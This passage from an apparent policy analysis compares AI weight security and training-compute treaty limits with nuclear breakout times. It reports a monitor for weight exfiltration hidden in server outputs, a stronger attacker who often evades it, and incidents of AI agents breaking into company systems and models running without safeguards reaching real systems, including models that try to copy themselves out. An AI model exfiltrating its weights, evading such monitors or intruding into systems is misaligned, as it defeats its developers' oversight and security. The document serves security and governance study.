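The experiment covered four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the team used 250 answers from an honest server to set up the monitor, then tested it on 1,000 sequences of 250 answers, drawn at random from a separate pool. They tried a weaker attacker and a stronger one who knows more about how the server selects words. The monitor detected the weaker attacker in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never flagged an honest server.

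The stronger attacker was often invisible. The next table gives the share of sequences in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers, at three speeds of leak:

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Honest copies of the last two models gave inconsistent outputs more often, which made it easier for the attacker to hide a leak. But the stronger attacker's leaks were roughly three to eighteen times slower than the weaker attacker's. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter but would not protect a small secret, such as a password.

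They also ran the 2025 method on the same answers, with an alarm at the first word it classed as dangerous. It missed the weaker attacker completely and falsely flagged the honest server in at least 98% of sequences. The comparison is a bit unfair to the earlier work, which deliberately left open how many dangerous words should trigger an alarm, but it shows that that number matters a lot.

If the company checks every answer, a busy server produces six to fourteen answers within seconds. If it checks one in a thousand, the server will have sent out thousands by then, which still amount to very little of a terabyte. It is harder to ensure that the monitor's baseline is set while the server is known not to be leaking. Otherwise, the baseline would include the leak as normal behavior. A change in the software, or in what users ask, may require a new baseline. The method checks only the answers,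 so it would not detect an employee copying the file from storage.

### What laboratories do now

In 2024 the RAND Corporation published a scale of five security levels for model weights, whose terms have since become standard. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand most of their top-priority operations.

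The draft standard from March 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to say what level 5 would involve. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but being named in the acknowledgements doesn't mean their companies endorse the standard. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

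Against this attacker, Thiergart and colleagues would cut the whole development network off from the internet. The most sensitive models would be kept in enclaves inside it, each confined to a single building, with the hardware limit at its boundary. Anything larger than the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, under guard. They acknowledge in their draft that this would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Nobody could enter the protected rooms alone, and critical operations on the models would need two people's approval.

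The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. A stolen public model seems to keep its lead for less than six months, so a laboratory that waited for clear signs of an attack before deciding would probably be too late to protect its current model.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced safeguards it calls ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's report, they include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and they protect weights against thieves who do not work for a state. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, likewise describes the bandwidth limits as a way to stop anyone from taking the complete weights. By Anthropic's description, ASL-3 falls short of RAND's two highest levels, where the opponent is typically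 a state.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes security measures in more detail. A second employee has to approve access to weights. Only approved software runs on staff computers, privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and the storage system blocks any attempt to write weights outside the protected area. Requests from unapproved networks fail even with a valid password. The hourly login is a small example of the comparison of times, because it limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Most of the other measures are meant to keep a thief from reaching the weights, and would do little to stop one who had already got past them.

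### Thefts so far

No laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider has stolen the weights of a leading model. This is less reassuring than it would be for plutonium, because someone can steal weights without leaving any sign.

The closest well-documented case involved designs rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. According to American prosecutors, Google discovered this in December 2023, about 19 months later. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. This is only one case, and Google may well guard weights more closely than documents. Still, 19 months is several times as long as a stolen model would take to become outdated.

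Governments complain most about distillation, a form of copying that takes no weights. A company puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three American agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic (2026) also lists distillation among the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A limit on outgoing data does little to prevent distillation, because it lets the model's answers through. The distilled model is usually weaker than the original, which may be one reason weights remain worth stealing.

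Intruders now also include AI systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describes how AI agents ran code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during tests, got into real computer systems. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they suggest that an intrusion may proceed faster than a human security team is used to, and that the intruder may start from inside the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave measures designed for it to a later draft.

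### Which nuclear measures carry over

Physical protection applies best to model weights, because the owner can act immediately and a limit on outgoing data serves the same purpose as the barriers around a vault. Walls and guards also matter, since a network limit can't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

Encrypting weights is the counterpart of keeping nuclear material in a form that takes longer to convert. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, much as spent fuel is useless without a reprocessing plant, though breaking good encryption would take far longer than building the plant. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the draft standard calls for chips that decrypt them only internally and can erase them if someone tampers with the hardware. Current chips don't fully do this, and their makers generally don't promise protection against physical attack.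 New features of this kind take years to develop.

Accounting cannot reveal the theft because the original is still there. Recovery also fails, since the thief can make any number of copies before anyone comes looking. A government that seized a stolen copy, or bombed the data centre that held it, could never know whether others remained.

That leaves punishing the thief afterwards, which requires proof. Brown and colleagues tested three defences that work on the model itself. One makes the model harder to shrink, and another makes the weights harder to find. The third, which they judged most promising, is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It needs few resources and survives a fair amount of alteration. It would help in court against a company that sold the model openly, but much less against an intelligence service that ran it in private,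 because the owner would need to obtain the copy to examine it.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that guards weights could also support international agreements by letting each side verify where the other's models are and who has access to them. This verification would work only for weights that had been inside such a system from the start, because the system would not reveal copies made earlier.

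## Breakout time as a basis for limits on AI training

A government or company training its own AI model may need months on thousands of chips, and during that time others can look for the chips, the power supply and the staff. Several proposals for international limits on AI therefore concentrate on training, although anyone who steals a finished model skips that step.

The duration depends on the number of arithmetic operations the training requires ($W$), the number of chips ($N$), the speed of each chip ($s$) and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice ($u$, the utilization):

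$$t_{\text{training}} = \frac{W}{N \times s \times u}$$

Like a breakout time for uranium, this is work divided by capacity. The usual unit of capacity is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. For $10^{26}$ operations, ten thousand of them need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

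or about 290 days. Other combinations give very different times:

| H100 chips | $10^{22}$ operations | $10^{24}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

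The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that expects that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft of a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at $10^{23}$.

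These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, four times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Smaller groups could stay unmonitored because they would take years to reach the banned $10^{24}$ operations. In the table above, 16 chips need five years. The draft's commentary gives two years because it assumes 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. Two years is the better figure for planning because it allows for a capable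 violator, just as the IAEA's conversion times assume a well-prepared state.

An appendix to the draft puts these training times next to a timetable for finding and registering existing clusters:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
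| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable has the same weakness as the IAEA's timeliness goals, since its deadlines leave little time to respond to a breach. If the owner of a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips started training on the first day and inspectors found it on the tenth, they would have about 40 hours to confirm the breach and stop it. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish within the first day. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by having governments locate the large clusters before the agreement takes effect. The draft also sets a legal deadline of 120 days for registering every covered cluster, much shorter than the two years its appendix allows for the smallest.

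The limit on memory was added later. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition made it too easy to spread a banned run over many small, unregistered groups of chips, and estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of doing so.

Registration does not slow down a government that breaks out openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips and run existing models on them. A state with 100,000 H100s in registered data centres could expel the inspectors and reach $10^{24}$ operations within hours, or $10^{26}$ within a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips may make the breakout time too short. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against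 this because the chips are useful and they think governments can monitor them. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, but the draft does not require them.

### Starting from the warning time

MIRI's draft starts with a limit on computation, and the breakout time follows from it. Under a September 2026 proposal modeled on the 2015 Iran deal, governments would instead decide first how much warning they need. They would then set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team would take at least that long to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning a model that could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The target is a breakout time of two to three years.

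The target is this long partly because researchers use each AI model to help build the next, which speeds up progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous model, but only six months for the rest. A freeze at 80% would leave six months of warning, and a freeze at 60% would leave 18. Freezing at a level that is safe in itself may therefore still leave too little warning.

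The other reason is that estimates of breakout time are uncertain. The proposal assumes that institutions need about a year to react and that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If governments aim for a breakout time of three years and the true figure is a third of that, they still have one year. If they aim for one year, the same error could leave them only four months.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting fewer chips or weaker models, and could loosen one limit if they tightened the other, much as the Iran deal did with centrifuges and uranium. They would also tighten the limits if someone leaked a more efficient training method. The proposal also favours destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, on the view that AI was only one to two years from improving itself without help.

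Destroying weights would probably gain less time than this suggests. Nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released, and by Raschka's measure the best of them is only about three months behind the best public closed model. Deleting the closed models would therefore set a violator back by about three months, or somewhat more if laboratories also deleted stronger unreleased models. Most of a two-year breakout time would have to come from limits on chips.

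Those limits would be severe. If training a dangerous model took $10^{26}$ operations, a country kept two years from breakout could have about 4,000 H100s running at 40% utilization, and one kept three years away could have about 2,700. Companies have already made about 20 million advanced AI chips. Nearly all of them would have to be switched off or placed where their owner could not seize them. As with enrichment, a cap low enough to give ample warning leaves too little capacity for ordinary commercial use.

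### Where the comparison with Iran breaks down

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. A permitted AI model resembles uranium enriched to 60%, because much of the work is already done. The proposal exaggerates the difference between the two by treating every kilogram of enriched uranium as equally hard to make, as if a partly enriched stock did nothing to speed up the rest. The real difference is that an AI model can help researchers improve AI development, while enriched uranium cannot help them design better centrifuges.

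A more serious problem is that nobody knows $W$. The separative work needed for a given amount of weapons-grade uranium follows from physics, and analysts of the Iran deal disagreed about the rest of the calculation by at most a factor of two or three. For AI, there is no agreed definition of a dangerous capability, and no known number of operations that produces one. Ten thousand H100s would need 29 days if that number is $10^{25}$ and eight years if it is $10^{27}$. An official who promised a one-year breakout time for AI would be guessing at $W$, the most important number in the calculation.

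Breakout time also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap that gives 290 days of warning today gives 98 days next year and 33 days the year after. To keep the breakout time constant, governments would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

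Steady progress also makes the long times in the first table misleading, because a patient violator can wait for better methods before starting. If a run would take $T$ years with today's methods, and the violator waits $x$ years, the total time is

$$t = x + \frac{T}{3^{x}}.$$

The total time, including both waiting and training, is shortest when the violator waits until the run would take $1/\ln 3$ of a year, or about 11 months. A cluster of 100 H100s, which needs 80 years for $10^{26}$ operations today, could reach the same capability in about five years by waiting for four and then training for 11 months. During those four years inspectors could find only the chips, because the training run would not have started.

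The main argument for the most controversial part of MIRI's draft, a ban on research that makes training more efficient, is that if it held, the breakout time would stop shrinking. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research, so the ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and acknowledge that small efforts might escape notice.

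Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. On this view, any breakout time would last only for a limited period, as Iran's was meant to.

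### What inspectors could find, and how soon

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that observers can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Such a site draws about ten megawatts and has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

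The figure of 10,000 depends largely on one test, in which a program classified satellite images of buildings. It found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But hiding a site would make it harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Epoch AI has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips made so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

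The short summary *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could enforce a pause as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long it can take. Ten thousand H100s can do $10^{26}$ operations in 290 days, and 5,000, which satellites might miss, can do the same in 580 days. Whether a pause is enforceable therefore depends on both the size of the smallest visible site and the time a violator is willing to spend.

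Satellites alone are far from sufficient to enforce MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations. A site barely large enough for them to detect could exceed the limit in three days, and one a hundredth of that size could do so in less than a year. Satellites would work much better for a limit of $10^{26}$, since any site that could exceed it within nine months would be large enough to detect, unless its owner concealed it.

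Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site has to be before observers can find it. They do not estimate how long the search would take or discuss the response to a detection. Four of the eight proposals they compare, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe verification methods without setting a limit on computation, so there is no training time to compare with the speed of those methods.

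Inspectors have one advantage over their nuclear counterparts because they can look for a data centre while its owner is building it or leaving it idle. The search may therefore begin long before the training does. This does not help against a cluster hidden before the agreement took effect.

At declared sites, detection depends partly on how often inspectors visit. If visits come at random and average one a month, the chance of at least one during a 290-day run is almost 100%, but for a three-day run it is about 9%. Short runs on large clusters therefore need continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They warn that a determined state could probably get around all of these until researchers have developed them much further. In *Mechanisms to Verify International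 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart likewise expect testing and installation to take substantial time. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, but nobody can say how quickly a whistleblower will come forward.

Faster detection also helps little if governments are slow to agree on what they have found. MIRI's draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Once the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, approves an inspection of a suspected site, the country has 24 hours to grant access. These periods are short by IAEA standards, but together they exceed the three days that 10,000 H100s take to perform $10^{24}$ operations.

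The Council must also approve every such inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which Iran could not do under the 2015 deal. A refusal would be a warning, and the draft allows governments to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. But they would have to decide without the evidence an inspection might have given them.

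### Information instead of warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a more modest agreement, without a cap, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Even this agreement depends on fast detection. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a secret run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery "provides information, not a warning".

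This is the nuclear problem of timely warning, but recovery is less likely because nobody can be sure of finding every copy of the model. Even stopping a training run near its end may achieve little, because developers save versions of the model during training, and one saved 85% of the way through may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties agree in advance.

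Monitoring of that kind could also expose sensitive information. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same details could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a rival can store records that look harmless now and learn more from them later.

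Daley describes a loop that could defeat an agreement. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, and the restrictions leave doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. The nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 are a precedent. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

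The conflict between early warning and secrecy is greatest inside declared data centres, where permitted and forbidden work would run on the same chips. Searching for hidden data centres causes less conflict, because satellite images and sales records reveal little about how a laboratory trains its models. Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the conflict inside declared data centres too, using secure computers that examine the sensitive data and report only whether it shows compliance. Daley favours the same general approach but considers it unproven against a determined state.

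He also points out that training is a temporary proxy for capability. Developers can now get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing time on each problem. A limit on training does not cover that improvement, and inspectors watching for training runs would not see it.

### When someone else has already done the work

The training time at the start of this section assumes that the violator begins from nothing. If it already has a model that took $W_0$ operations to train, a rough estimate of the remaining time is

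$$t_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{W - W_0}{N \times s \times u}.$$

Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ operations to train and the violator obtains a copy of one that took $9 \times 10^{25}$. Ten thousand H100s could then finish the training in 29 days instead of 290. This assumes that all the earlier training counts toward the new model, which is a simplification because one model may be a poor starting point for another, but it shows how much a copied model can weaken a limit on chips. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a state that suddenly acquired a large stock of enriched uranium.

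Publishing a model immediately shortens the breakout time of everyone with enough chips to continue its training, while a theft shortens it only for the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with. Theft is harder to plan for, because the owner may never notice it. Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium but cannot establish that it has no copy of a rival's model. A cautious planner would therefore have to calculate every capable state's breakout time from the best model it might have stolen.

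Some proposals try to account for earlier training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a limit of $10^{27}$ operations, and if someone trains an existing model further, it counts all of the original model's computation plus whatever was added. A company could not evade the limit by starting from a published model and declaring only its own share. But the rule only changes how computation is counted, so it would not slow a violator who ignored it.

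MIRI's draft uses its lower limit of $10^{23}$ operations for the same purpose. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and many of their weights were public. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent large changes to them. On their assumptions, however, 16 unregistered chips could do $10^{23}$ operations of further training in 73 days, while the same chips would need two years to reach the limit for a new model.

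If a published model is dangerous without further training, inspectors have no training to detect. Governments would then have to control the use of AI models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues expect would require much more invasive measures.
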